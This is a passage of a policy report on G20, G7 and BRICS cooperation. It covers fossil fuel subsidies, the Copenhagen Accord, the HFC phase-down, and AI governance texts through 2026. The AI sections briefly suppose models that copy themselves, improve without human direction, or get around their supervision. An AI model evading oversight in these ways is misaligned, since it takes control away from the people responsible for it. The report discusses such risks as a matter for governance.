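The last column shows why some reports put fossil fuel subsidies in the trillions. *Underpriced and Overused*, an IMF paper by Black, Celniak and colleagues (2025), estimates that direct subsidies, which hold prices below the cost of supply, came to $725 billion worldwide in 2024. It puts the environmental and other costs that fuel prices failed to cover, including traffic congestion, at $6.7 trillion. Aldy finds it odd to call these uncovered costs a subsidy, since many governments deal with pollution through emission limits instead of fuel taxes. The larger figure is useful for judging how far prices are from covering the harm, but the direct figure is a fairer measure of the G20's record because its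 leaders never promised to tax pollution.

### What the peer reviews covered

In 2013 the G20 approved a system of voluntary peer reviews of fossil fuel subsidies. A government lists and explains its subsidies, then a panel of other governments and international organisations, chaired by the OECD, examines the list. Countries volunteer in pairs, one rich and one emerging, to avoid complaints about double standards. China and the United States went first in 2016, followed by Germany and Mexico in 2017 and Indonesia and Italy in 2019.

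The reviews did produce detail that had been hard to find. Germany's review identified 22 measures worth $17.6 billion in 2016, according to the Green Fiscal Policy Network (2017). Only two, worth $1.6 billion, were due to end, both because of an existing EU commitment on hard coal. Italy's review covered 39 measures, 35 of them tax breaks. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a think tank, reviewers praised Indonesia's price reforms of 2014 to 2017, but subsidies gradually returned when oil prices rose and the government held domestic prices down.

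Governments could decline to be reviewed, and a government under review could decide which subsidies to include. Argentina and Canada announced a joint review in 2018, and France and India did so in 2019. Neither pair had finished by July 2021, when the OECD and IEA's *Update on recent progress in reform of inefficient fossil-fuel subsidies* appeared.

Skovgaard sees the reviews mainly as a way for officials to learn and for governments to admit that a policy is a subsidy. He also credits the G20 with getting the OECD permission to scrutinise G20 members' subsidies. But Clean Energy Wire's *Fossil fuel subsidy phase-out stalls* reports that the United States, which proposed the original promise, has since asked the OECD to remove its data, and that the 2025 inventory leaves it out.

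### Subsidies since 2009

The OECD and IEA calculated that G20 countries gave fossil fuels $161.8 billion in support through their budgets and tax systems in 2010, the first year with comparable figures, and $159.3 billion in 2020. Inflation made the fall larger in real terms, but the pandemic had also cut demand for fuel in 2020.

These figures leave out fuel sold below market prices. With that included, G20 subsidies reached $852 billion in 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up energy prices. This was twice the yearly average of the previous decade, according to a policy brief for T20 Brasil. Subsidies were still $794 billion in 2023.

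Worldwide, direct support for fossil fuels fell from $1,031 billion in 2023 to $916 billion in 2024, the latest year with data, according to the OECD's *Government support for fossil fuels remains high despite a 10% decline* (2025). The OECD attributes the fall largely to the end of emergency help with energy bills, along with lower market prices. IISD's *Fossil Fuel Subsidies Explained*, which uses an IMF estimate in place of missing US data, puts the total at $921 billion for 2024 and a record $1.76 trillion for 2022.

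Subsidy totals follow the price of oil more closely than the outcome of any summit. In the petrol example, if the export price rises from $0.70 to $1.00 and the home price stays at $0.30, the subsidy grows from $0.40 to $0.70 without any new decision. Subsidies are probably growing in the same way now. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz pushed oil above $100 a barrel, and by 7 April 2026 about 43 countries had brought in price caps, subsidies or fuel tax cuts, according to IISD's *The USD 1.2 Trillion Problem*.

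Ending fossil fuel subsidies should benefit the country that does it, so free-riding does not explain the failure to end them very well. Black and colleagues estimate that ending direct subsidies would make the world better off by 0.5 percent of GDP and cut carbon dioxide emissions in 2035 by 6 percent. The subsidies also do little for the poor, since the poorest fifth of households get about 8 cents of each dollar. Aldy suggests that finance ministries, which already disliked the subsidies, hoped an international promise would help them win arguments at home. India and Indonesia reformed their subsidies after oil prices fell in 2014, when drivers would notice the change least. The US administration proposed ending tax breaks for producers, but Congress would not pass the change.

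The G7, a smaller group, agreed to stricter wording that set a 2025 deadline for ending inefficient subsidies. Hizliok, Monsignori and Scheer found that only Canada, Germany and Italy had written a deadline into domestic policy, and that only Canada had published guidelines for deciding which subsidies were inefficient. In 2025, the G7's leaders did not repeat the promise.

### Copenhagen: a deal among five countries

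Three months after Pittsburgh, more than 100 national leaders went to Copenhagen for the UN climate conference. They wanted an agreement to follow the Kyoto Protocol's first round of targets, which applied only to industrialised countries. Those countries met their combined target, by Aldy's account, but global carbon dioxide emissions still grew by nearly 60 percent between 1990 and 2012. A new agreement could do little to limit emissions without China and India.

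The official negotiators worked on two texts but could not finish them. Meanwhile, a group of major economies and representatives of regional groups negotiated informally. On the last evening, President Obama settled the remaining points with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa, without the European Union in the room. The resulting Copenhagen Accord was not based on either official text, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009), and the media reported its details before the closing session began.

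That session lasted nearly 13 hours. Most negotiating groups wanted to adopt the Accord, but adoption required consensus and a few developing countries refused. Some of them objected to its content. Ian Fry, the delegate for Tuvalu, a Pacific island state that rising seas could destroy, told the conference that his country could not accept it (Stabroek News, *Some poor nations slam accord*, 2009). Delegates from Cuba, Sudan and Venezuela attacked both the weak result and the way a few leaders had reached it (Kaieteur News, 2009). Bolivia's president, Evo Morales, had already complained to the conference about a small group of leaders deciding at the last minute.

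After overnight talks led by the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, the conference agreed only to "take note" of the Accord. Robert Orr, a senior UN official, claimed that this gave it the same legal validity as acceptance. The Third World Network, which was critical of the deal, replied that in UN language the phrase gives a document a low or neutral status. Third World Resurgence reported that China, which had helped write the Accord, pointed out that it was not a treaty to be signed. Orr's reading is hard to defend, because the conference chose the phrase so that the objectors would not have to accept the text.

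Yet more than 140 countries eventually associated themselves with the Accord, and most of its content returned in UN agreements:

| Copenhagen, 2009 | Cancún, 2010 | Paris, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders recognise that warming should stay below 2°C | All countries adopt this as a goal | "Well below" 2°C, with efforts to stop at 1.5°C |
| Rich and developing countries list their own targets or actions | The UN formally records them | Every member must submit a plan and renew it every five years |
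| International checks on what both groups report | Adopted, with separate systems for each group | One system, with flexibility for poorer countries |
| $30 billion over three years, rising to $100 billion a year by 2020 | Adopted, along with a Green Climate Fund | The $100 billion continues to 2025, followed by a higher goal |

The Mexican hosts at Cancún consulted more openly than the Danes had at Copenhagen. Only Bolivia still objected, and Patricia Espinosa, the Mexican foreign minister who chaired the talks, ruled that consensus did not give one country a veto. She could do this because everyone else supported the text, whereas the Danish chair had faced several objectors and many other delegates who had only just seen the document.

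Aldy thinks the reviews promised at Pittsburgh prepared the way for the Accord's system of national pledges and international checks. The two are clearly similar, but economists had proposed such systems years earlier, so the G20 may have had little influence. Governments did not connect their subsidy promises to their climate pledges. Of the 30 members of the G20 and the Asia-Pacific forum APEC that had agreed to end subsidies, 22 listed climate targets or actions under the Accord, and none of those 22 mentioned subsidies.

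The Paris Agreement also kept the Accord's main weakness. Countries choose their own targets, and they must have a plan but are not obliged to achieve it. Naidoo and Gulati, in *Can G20 South Africa shift the global climate action agenda?*, cite a projection that the plans submitted by October 2024 would lead to 2.6°C of warming this century. Tuvalu's complaint about the Accord's content was therefore justified, even though the later process was much fairer.

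### HFCs: from Sunnylands to Kigali

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are gases that cool refrigerators and air conditioners. Manufacturers adopted them because the Montreal Protocol was phasing out older gases that destroyed the ozone layer. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but they trap a lot of heat. The treaty counts one tonne of HFC-134a, a common type, as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

In 2009 the island states of Micronesia and Mauritius proposed extending the Montreal Protocol to cut HFCs. The United States, Canada and Mexico soon made a similar proposal. China, India and Brazil resisted, arguing that a treaty on the ozone layer was the wrong place to address a climate problem. They also worried about what the substitutes would cost and who owned the patents on them.

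China's position changed first. In June 2013, Presidents Obama and Xi Jinping met at the Sunnylands estate in California and agreed to work together on reducing HFCs through the Montreal Protocol. At the G20 summit in St Petersburg that September, all the leaders backed using the Protocol's expertise and institutions to reduce HFCs. To reassure doubters, they kept the reporting of HFC emissions under the UN climate convention. Obama and Xi also agreed at the summit to support a formal negotiating group.

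India had endorsed the G20 text, but a month later, at the Protocol's annual meeting in Bangkok, it was still resisting formal talks. It did not put forward its own proposal until 2015. The Protocol's members then agreed to work towards an amendment in 2016, and they adopted one in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October that year, after negotiating all night.

The G20 deserves only a small part of the credit for the phase-down of HFCs. Its text came four years after the first proposals and three months after the United States and China reached an understanding at Sunnylands, which mattered more. The G20 did get India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia to accept publicly that the Montreal Protocol could be used, which made the legal objection harder to repeat. The Protocol's members still had to bargain over dates and money for another three years.

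The limits in the Kigali Amendment are binding. Each country's cuts are measured against a baseline calculated from its past use:

| Countries | First limits | Final limit |
|---|---|---|
| Most industrialised countries | 10% cut in 2019, 40% in 2024 | 85% cut by 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China and Brazil | Freeze in 2024, cuts from 2029 | 80% cut by 2045 |
| Ten hot countries, including India, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia | Freeze in 2028, cuts from 2032 | 85% cut by 2047 |

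Russia and four of its neighbours have a slightly different schedule. The hot countries got extra time because some substitutes work less well in high temperatures.

The amendment took effect in 2019. UNEP's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft briefing by the UN's environment programme, counted 173 ratifications by July 2026 among the Protocol's 198 members. Madagascar became the 174th in August, according to IIR's *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change* (2026). Nearly all countries have met their first limits, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The early limits were fairly easy for many developing countries to meet because their baselines include an allowance for the older gases that HFCs were replacing. The cuts they must make from 2029 will be harder. UNEP expects the schedule, if countries keep to it, to prevent emissions equivalent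 to more than 80 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050.

### Why the HFC promise became law

The G20's subsidy promise failed even though universal bodies adopted similar language. The UN included the reform of inefficient subsidies in its development goals in 2015, and nearly every government accepted similar wording at the Glasgow climate conference in 2021, but the wording was still too vague to oblige anyone to do anything.

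The Montreal Protocol provides a measurable baseline, a fund and a trade penalty for the HFC phase-down, while no treaty provided any of these for the promise on fossil fuel subsidies. A country's HFC consumption is what it produces plus what it imports, minus what it exports, with each gas weighted by how much it warms the planet. Governments already reported similar figures for the older gases. The Protocol's existing fund helps developing countries pay, and has now approved $172 million for the first stage of HFC plans in 91 of them. From 2033, parties to the HFC amendment are due to stop trading HFCs with countries outside it, a penalty of the kind Nordhaus wanted for his climate club.

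Phasing down HFCs was also politically easier than cutting fossil fuel subsidies. Fairly few companies make HFCs, and several of the largest already had substitutes to sell. The US Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with strong support from the industry. Drivers who lose subsidised petrol have nothing to make up for the loss unless the government compensates them. A better G20 text would have made the subsidy promise easier to check, but governments would probably still have broken it when oil prices rose.

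The Kigali Amendment offers only limited lessons for other risks. Its method worked for one group of chemicals with known substitutes, under a treaty whose parties already had nearly 30 years of practice. That method would be much harder to apply to fossil fuels as a whole.

### G20 climate texts since 2025

Naidoo and Gulati found that every G20 leaders' declaration since 2008 had mentioned climate change, and that the leaders had made 152 commitments on it. The Johannesburg declaration of November 2025 also mentioned it, despite opposition from the United States. IISD's *Solo Acts* (2025) notes that the leaders reaffirmed earlier commitments on renewable energy and energy efficiency. They did not repeat the promise on subsidies or commit to moving away from fossil fuels.

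The promise had dropped out of the joint text before, in 2017, because the first Trump administration opposed it. The other members put it in a separate plan until it returned to a joint declaration in 2019. This time it has less support. The United States left the Paris Agreement again in January 2026, and its G20 presidency has no working group on climate. The Financial Stability Board had already paused new work on climate policy because its members were divided.

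Some governments have moved to smaller coalitions. One of these, on phasing out fossil fuel incentives, has 17 members. Seven have published or updated a list of their subsidies, and two, Belgium and the Netherlands, have submitted plans to end them. Canada, France and the United Kingdom are members, but China, India and Russia, which are among the largest subsidisers, are not.

The UN has not filled the gap. At its climate conference in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, more than 80 countries asked for a roadmap away from fossil fuels but could not get it into the final text. Brazil promised to write one itself. As G20 host in 2027, the United Kingdom could revive the subsidy promise, but it would need either the United States' agreement or another declaration made without the United States. The HFC limits do not depend on who hosts the G20, and most industrialised countries' next cut, to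 70 percent below their baselines, is due in 2029.

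## Artificial intelligence in the G7 and G20

All G7 and G20 agreements on artificial intelligence are voluntary, unlike the limits on HFCs. The G7 has gone further than the G20 in describing extreme risks and asking companies to report on them, but the G20 includes China, which has the strongest AI companies outside the United States.

### The principles of 2019

In May 2019, the OECD's members and a few other countries adopted a recommendation on AI containing ten principles. In June, under Japan's presidency, G20 ministers copied these almost word for word, and G20 leaders welcomed them at the Osaka summit.

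Five of the principles apply to anyone who develops or runs an AI system. The system should benefit people, respect their rights, be open enough for them to challenge its results, work safely, and have someone accountable for it. The other five apply to governments, which should fund research, build infrastructure, adapt their rules, train workers and cooperate with one another.

China, India and Russia do not belong to the OECD and had not signed its recommendation, so the G20 brought them into the agreement. But the principles were loose enough for almost any government or company to say it was following them. For example, developers were to include safeguards such as "capacity for human determination" where appropriate. In 2024 the OECD's members added that people should be able to override or shut down a system that behaves in undesired ways. South Africa's G20 text in 2025 still referred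 to the principles as adopted in 2019.

### The Hiroshima code and who reports under it

The G7 took up artificial intelligence in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and named its talks the Hiroshima AI Process after that year's summit city. In October its leaders endorsed a code of conduct with eleven actions for organisations that develop the most advanced AI. Under the code, these organisations should test their models before and after release, partly through outside testers, and protect them from theft. They should also publish what the models can and cannot do, and share information about incidents.

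The code lists risks that companies should look for, including help with making chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The last of these is probably the closest either group has come to naming loss of control.

Nobody had to show that they were following the code, so in 2024 the G7 asked the OECD for a way to monitor it (G7, *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*, 2024). The OECD's reporting scheme opened in February 2025 (OECD, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*). Companies fill in a questionnaire about how they find and manage risks, secure their models, inform the public, label AI-generated content and support safety research. The OECD publishes the answers but does not check them.

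By the end of November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 from the first round and 35 from 2026. Some organisations reported in both rounds, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and apparently Google. None of the reports came from Meta, Elon Musk's xAI or any Chinese company. Many of the other organisations that reported have little to do with frontier AI, such as the Paris transport operator and a preparatory school in South Korea.

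Much of the growth in 2026 came from France, the G7's host, which had no reports in the first round and ten in the second, more than any other country. The OECD had launched a simpler questionnaire in Paris that May to attract smaller businesses, and announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it. Six months later, only about 20 of those had reported. Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI were among those that had not.

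For frontier AI, the number of reports matters much less than whether the few leading developers take part and answer truthfully. Most of the leading American developers take part, which is an achievement for a voluntary scheme. Publication also lets journalists and regulators compare a company's answers with its behaviour, but a company can still hide a dangerous test result by leaving it out.

G7 digital ministers praised the scheme when they met in Paris on 29 May 2026. In their declaration, they recognised that criminals or others could misuse AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities, but they did not mention models escaping human control. They also promised talks on making different methods of assessing AI risk easier to compare, which would help with one weakness of the reports.

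### The lunch at Evian

G7 leaders met at Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026. On the last day they had lunch with the heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, Kirton (2026) counted the lunch as only the second formal session with business representatives at a G7 summit. The first, in 2011, was with internet companies.

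*AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reports that the summit's official theme was the "safe, rapid and effective deployment" of AI. But the other governments were more worried about access to it. Days earlier the Trump administration, citing national security, had ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by suspending them for everyone. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI".

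*Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports, based on anonymous accounts of a closed lunch meeting, that Amodei and Hassabis asked for a coalition led by the United States to shape international rules and standards. Altman wanted an international forum for testing. Canada supported the coalition, but the lunch produced no binding commitments.

The leaders also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to advanced American models. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported that the scheme might offer a way around the US restrictions. The leaders did not agree on a joint declaration about access, according to DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron said that several democratic powers would start building a platform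 for common AI standards in the following months.

The G7 leaders' agreement on AI is in one paragraph of their *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026). They told their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI further, including its effects on productivity and jobs. They also asked the G7's group of cybersecurity experts to share more information about frontier models. Both are sensible tasks for existing officials, but neither limits what a company may build.

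Bitter (2026) is more generous, writing in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that the leaders agreed to "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. The phrase appears in a leaders' text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, but there it concerns research into how AI affects children and is not a promise to evaluate frontier models for catastrophic risks. Bitter argues more convincingly that the G7 has made itself the main place where rich governments meet the leading AI companies, and that China has no part in it.

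### From Cape Town to Chapel Hill

The G20 does include China, but its recent texts on AI have mainly been about economic development. South Africa's task force on AI produced *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025), a chair's statement from Cape Town. Less than a year later, the United States' Innovation working group produced *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which ministers adopted in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 2 September, together with a longer ministerial statement.

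| | South Africa, 2025 | United States, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Chair's statement | Consensus of the ministers present |
| Main aim | A fair share of AI's benefits for developing countries, especially in Africa | Investment, growth and faster adoption |
| Right to regulate | Each jurisdiction may regulate AI, in line with international law | Members should make their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" |
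| International work | Support for UN resolutions on AI and a UNESCO facility to advise governments | Voluntary cooperation and international discussions |
| Catastrophic risk or loss of control | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The leaders' declaration at Johannesburg that November followed the South African approach. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* welcomed its emphasis on "human-centered" and "development-oriented" AI, and warned that the United States, which had boycotted the summit, risked becoming a "rule-taker". That seems unlikely for frontier AI, because companies under US jurisdiction build most of the strongest models.

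The American texts also partly continue earlier G20 work. G20 leaders had already promised a "pro-innovation" approach to AI at New Delhi in 2023. South Africa's task force discussed deepfakes, local languages and computing power for Africa, but it said no more than the Americans did about a model that its operators cannot control.

The Carolina Principles list 24 aims, arranged by stage from research to adoption. They never use the words "artificial intelligence". The ministers wanted to draw general lessons from older technologies and apply them to any new one. Most of the aims concern research funding, testing sites, public purchasing and faster permits, and are hardly controversial.

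The aims that matter most for catastrophic risk concern regulation. Governments would apply existing rules for each sector "where appropriate" and limit new rules to "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address". They would also consider what people lose when regulation delays a technology.

Leaving AI to existing sector regulators works well for many uses. A medical regulator already knows how to judge whether a tool for reading scans is accurate enough, and a separate AI regulator might only repeat that work. But a frontier model doesn't belong to any one sector. It can write software, advise a chemist and run a business, and it might do serious harm inside the company that built it, before anyone has sold it to a hospital or a bank. In most countries, no existing regulator is responsible for that risk.

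A government that wanted to regulate frontier models could therefore argue that loss of control is the kind of novel problem for which the Carolina Principles allow new rules. The ministers neither endorsed that argument nor ruled it out. Their aim of faster approval for supervised trials, which they described as lower risk, is harder to reconcile with it. Faster approval is reasonable for a delivery drone in a fenced field, but less so for a model that may be able to get around its supervision.

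The G20's *Innovation Ministerial Statement* (2026) discusses AI directly, in six parts on policy, public services, skills, intellectual property, standards and supply chains. The ministers acknowledged the 2019 principles and repeatedly called for "secure and trustworthy" AI, but the word "safety" appears only once, in a passage about comparing test data for traded goods. They also affirmed that consumers would decide which models best met their needs "through free market competition". Consumers can judge whether a chatbot is useful, but they have no way of knowing whether it could help someone make a virus, and most of the people it might harm would not be its customers.

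The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) celebrated the agreement, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called it "a historic moment of unity". South Africa had no say in the agreement because the United States had excluded the country from that year's meetings. Both texts represent only the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill".

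### The argument over new institutions

Before the Chapel Hill meeting, a White House official said that the United States would ask the G20 not to create any new institutions for governing AI, according to The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026). The two texts create none, so the United States got what it wanted on this point. Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, reported that the administration wanted the world to follow its lead on AI policy while its own officials were divided.

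There is a reasonable case for waiting. Governments do not yet understand frontier AI well, and an institution designed around the models of 2026 might be checking for the wrong things by 2028. Once an organisation has staff and a budget, it is slow to change and hard to close. The G20 also could not give a new body legal power.

The United States also has an interest in the outcome. The Next Web points out that a country with most of the leading developers has less to gain from international oversight than a country with none. The order to Anthropic in June showed that the US government is willing to restrict a frontier model when it sees a danger, but it doesn't want to share that decision.

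Canada signalled before the meeting that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. The European Union was in a difficult position because it already had in place what the United States was arguing against, in particular the AI Act, which regulates AI across all its member states. The Next Web expected that a G20 consensus against international oversight would make European enforcement look like an exception instead of a model. However, the EU did not have to change its law. The emphasis on national sovereignty protects governments that regulate strictly as well as those that hardly regulate, and the ministers added the phrase "applicable legal frameworks" to many of their aims.

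The better objection is that sovereignty does not help a country with risks that come from abroad. Brazil can regulate how its hospitals use an American model, but it cannot inspect the model during training in California. The Financial Stability Board partly answers the American worry about rigid institutions, because it shows that an institution with a broad enough task can take up a new danger. It originally focused on banking, but in the week of the Chapel Hill meeting its chair told G20 finance ministers that cyberattacks using AI were the most immediate threat to financial stability.

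### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain wants to take the G20 in a different direction. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, told reporters in September that Britain's ties with the United States, the EU and China would let it act as an "honest broker" on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He repeated the offer in a speech to the UN General Assembly and said Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek global principles and standards (Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*).

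He went much further on 30 November. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called for a "Manchester Compact" under which humans would always keep control. He had just received a letter about the growing risks from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. The Compact is still only a proposal, with four "guardrails" and no published text. Much of it has a precedent in what the G7 or G20 has already agreed:

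| Proposed guardrail | Nearest existing agreement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | The G20's 2019 principle on human determination | How anyone would test this in a frontier model |
| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | The Hiroshima code and its reports | Deadlines, and companies that do not take part |
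| Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks | Outside testing under the Hiroshima code | Whether a company has to let the experts in |
| AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors | The G7 ministers' 2026 text on misuse | Who counts as a bad actor |

The last question could be awkward because Macron wanted at Evian to keep advanced AI away from "authoritarian regimes", and some G20 members would suspect he meant them.

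Britain's first task in the G20 will be to win agreement on technical standards for developing advanced AI, according to ENIKOS's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 December. These will probably be more informative about the plan than the guardrails are. A standard might specify, for example, which tests a developer should run before letting a model work on its successor, and what result should make the developer stop.

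ENIKOS also says that Burnham's model is Gordon Brown's use of the G20 to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. The Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026) notes that leaders promised $1.1 trillion in London in 2009. The comparison makes the plan look more promising than it is, because the leaders in 2009 were reacting to losses that had already happened, while Burnham is asking governments to act before a disaster, which they have usually been worse at.

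The leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. When the Cabinet Office announced those dates in September, it emphasised economic stability and did not mention AI. By the end of November, Burnham was promising to put AI at the top of the agenda.

Britain intends to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This avoids subjecting British companies to rules that their rivals do not face. But it means Britain is asking other countries to accept safeguards that it has not yet put into its own law, even though Google DeepMind is based in London.

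### Where the United States and China stand

The Prime Minister's Office listed Burnham's conversations with Amodei and Hassabis, and a planned one with Altman, but announced no support from another government. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can lead on preventing loss of control but needs both the United States and China to take part.

President Trump has acknowledged some of the risks of AI but has called warnings that it threatens human existence a "HOAX". His officials have just persuaded G20 ministers to endorse national policies and voluntary cooperation, and they can cite that text against Britain. They would find independent checks on developers the hardest guardrail to accept if the checkers worked for an international body. They might more readily accept standards that each country applied to its own companies.

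China's view of the Compact is harder to predict. President Xi has criticised the idea of AI as a "game of rich nations", and Beijing wants developing countries to have more influence over the technology. It would probably dislike a text that Britain had first settled with Washington and American companies. Mathis (2026), in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*, reported in September that the American and Chinese governments had different concerns about AI, and that observers doubted they had the will to rein it in. The two countries have agreed on human control in one narrow case, when Xi and President Biden affirmed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

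### What Britain could achieve in a year

As G20 host, Britain can make frontier AI a priority, write the first draft and lend the AI Security Institute's experts to countries that have none. The G20 is also a better size for this problem than for pandemics, because nearly all the companies able to build the most capable models are in G20 countries, most of them in two.

That concentration makes agreement more valuable but harder to reach. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 19 of the G20's 21 members each have a 98 percent chance of accepting a text, while the United States and China each have a 50 percent chance. If they decide independently, the chance of consensus is about 17 percent. Leaving out the United States and China would raise it to 68 percent, but the text would cover very little of the world's frontier AI. South Africa could adopt a declaration without the United States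 in 2025 because much of it was still useful to the other members, whereas a Manchester Compact without the United States would lose most of its purpose.

Consensus is more likely if the United States and China make the same choice. If they were equally likely to both accept or both refuse, the chance of consensus would be 34 percent. The phase-down of HFCs began in roughly this way, with an understanding between Obama and Xi that the G20 then endorsed. Britain might therefore achieve more by helping the two governments reach a limited agreement early in 2027 than by first collecting signatures from everyone else.

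Leaders could probably agree to state that humans must remain in control of AI. Such a statement would require little of them, like the sentence on nuclear threats at Bali, and it would not change how any company trains a model. A promise to warn one another about serious incidents would be more useful. Governments would have to define a serious incident, name an office to receive reports and set a deadline for sending them. They could do that without a new institution, and even an arrangement between only the United States and China would be worth having. Either country could still hide an incident, and the other might not find out.

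A year is too short to achieve much more. Inspecting large computing centres or stopping a dangerous training run would require national laws and some way for rivals to verify each other's compliance. Even an agreed standard would need regular revision as models changed, and Britain's turn as host ends soon after the summit. South Korea is due to host in 2028 and has its own AI safety institute, which should help if its government wants to continue the work.

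It is not clear which permanent body could take over. China does not belong to the OECD, and the United States opposes new institutions for AI. It has also resisted giving the UN a central role, although the UN already has a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI. The Pandemic Fund survived an unsympathetic G20 host because it was based at the World Bank, and the Compact has no such base yet. The United States will also chair the G7 in 2027, so it could move any part of the subject it likes to that smaller group, which excludes China.

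## Artificial intelligence in BRICS

BRICS includes China but no G7 country, so it has no authority over most of the companies that build frontier AI. Its influence depends mainly on what its members ask for elsewhere, particularly at the UN. Its fullest text on AI is the governance statement its leaders adopted in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July 2025, during Brazil's presidency.

### The Rio statement

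The statement has 21 short paragraphs on subjects from copyright to AI's water use. The leaders wanted governments to work through the UN and to avoid fragmentation and duplication "at all costs". But they also wrote that AI governance must operate under "national regulatory frameworks", and that every country may make its own rules. They seem to have wanted the UN to be a place where governments talk and help poorer countries build skills, with no power to stop a company from training a model. In this respect they were fairly close to the Trump administration, which also wants national governments to keep control.

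The leaders differed from it on access, declaring that all countries have a right to develop and use AI and calling for cooperation on access to "critical components". These presumably include advanced chips, whose export to China the United States has restricted. The leaders also wanted public bodies and UN agencies to help write technical standards, so that companies from a few rich countries could not use the standards to keep out competitors. D'Auria quotes Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who wanted a "fair, inclusive, and equitable" model of governance.

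The leaders also encouraged open-source AI, meaning models that developers publish for anyone to download, run and alter. They expected this to help poorer countries build their own systems and let outside researchers check how models work. They qualified this with "in line with national policies and priorities", so no member has to make its models open.

All of this applies only to non-military uses of AI. That limit probably made agreement easier, because BRICS members disagree about military AI. In 2023, for example, Russia and India voted against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons that Brazil supported. But the limit also excludes some of the most dangerous uses, including AI in the command of nuclear weapons, which three BRICS members have.

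### How much concerns catastrophic risk

Three of the 21 paragraphs come close to addressing global catastrophic risk. In one, the leaders promised that humans would keep "ultimate authority and oversight". In another, they called for action on "both immediate and long-term risks" and against misuse, giving fraud, cyberattacks and data manipulation as examples. They did not mention biological weapons or models that developers cannot control, both of which the G7 had covered in its Hiroshima code.

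In the third paragraph, the leaders asked for "a prudent approach" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They worried mainly that a few actors would control AGI, which could increase inequality and make other countries dependent on those actors. This concern is reasonable, and governments with leading AI companies have less reason to raise it.

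However, spreading a dangerous capability more widely can make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose each organisation able to run a dangerous model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. With two such organisations, the yearly risk is about 2 percent, and with twenty it is about 18 percent. Outside scrutiny might make open models safer, but even if it halved each organisation's risk, the total for twenty would still be over 9 percent. Developers also cannot recall a model once others have copied it. Openness does far more good than harm for most of today's uses, but the leaders did not discuss when that might change.

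### New Delhi, September 2026

The leaders addressed AI again in the New Delhi Declaration of 12 September 2026. According to Webindia123's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026), they emphasised economic growth and sustainable development, and called for international cooperation to keep AI "safe, secure, inclusive and reliable". Zhang's summary for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026), has one sentence on AI, about its "immense opportunities". The priorities had hardly changed since Rio, though AI was now one subject among many in a general declaration. The declaration also reaffirmed the central role of the UN in the international system (BRICS, 2026).

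Individual leaders went further than the joint text. President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa proposed that BRICS set up an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI, according to Xinhua's *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026). Much of his proposal resembles the Manchester Compact that Burnham announced eleven weeks later:

| | Ramaphosa's proposal to BRICS | Burnham's proposal for the G20 |
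|---|---|---|
| Human control | Principles of "meaningful human control" | People can tell when AI goes wrong and step in |
| Incidents | Mandatory reporting of serious ones | Developers report them quickly |
| Outside checks | Independent scientific evaluation | Independent experts check how developers manage risks |
| More capable models | Progressively stronger safeguards | No specific guardrail |
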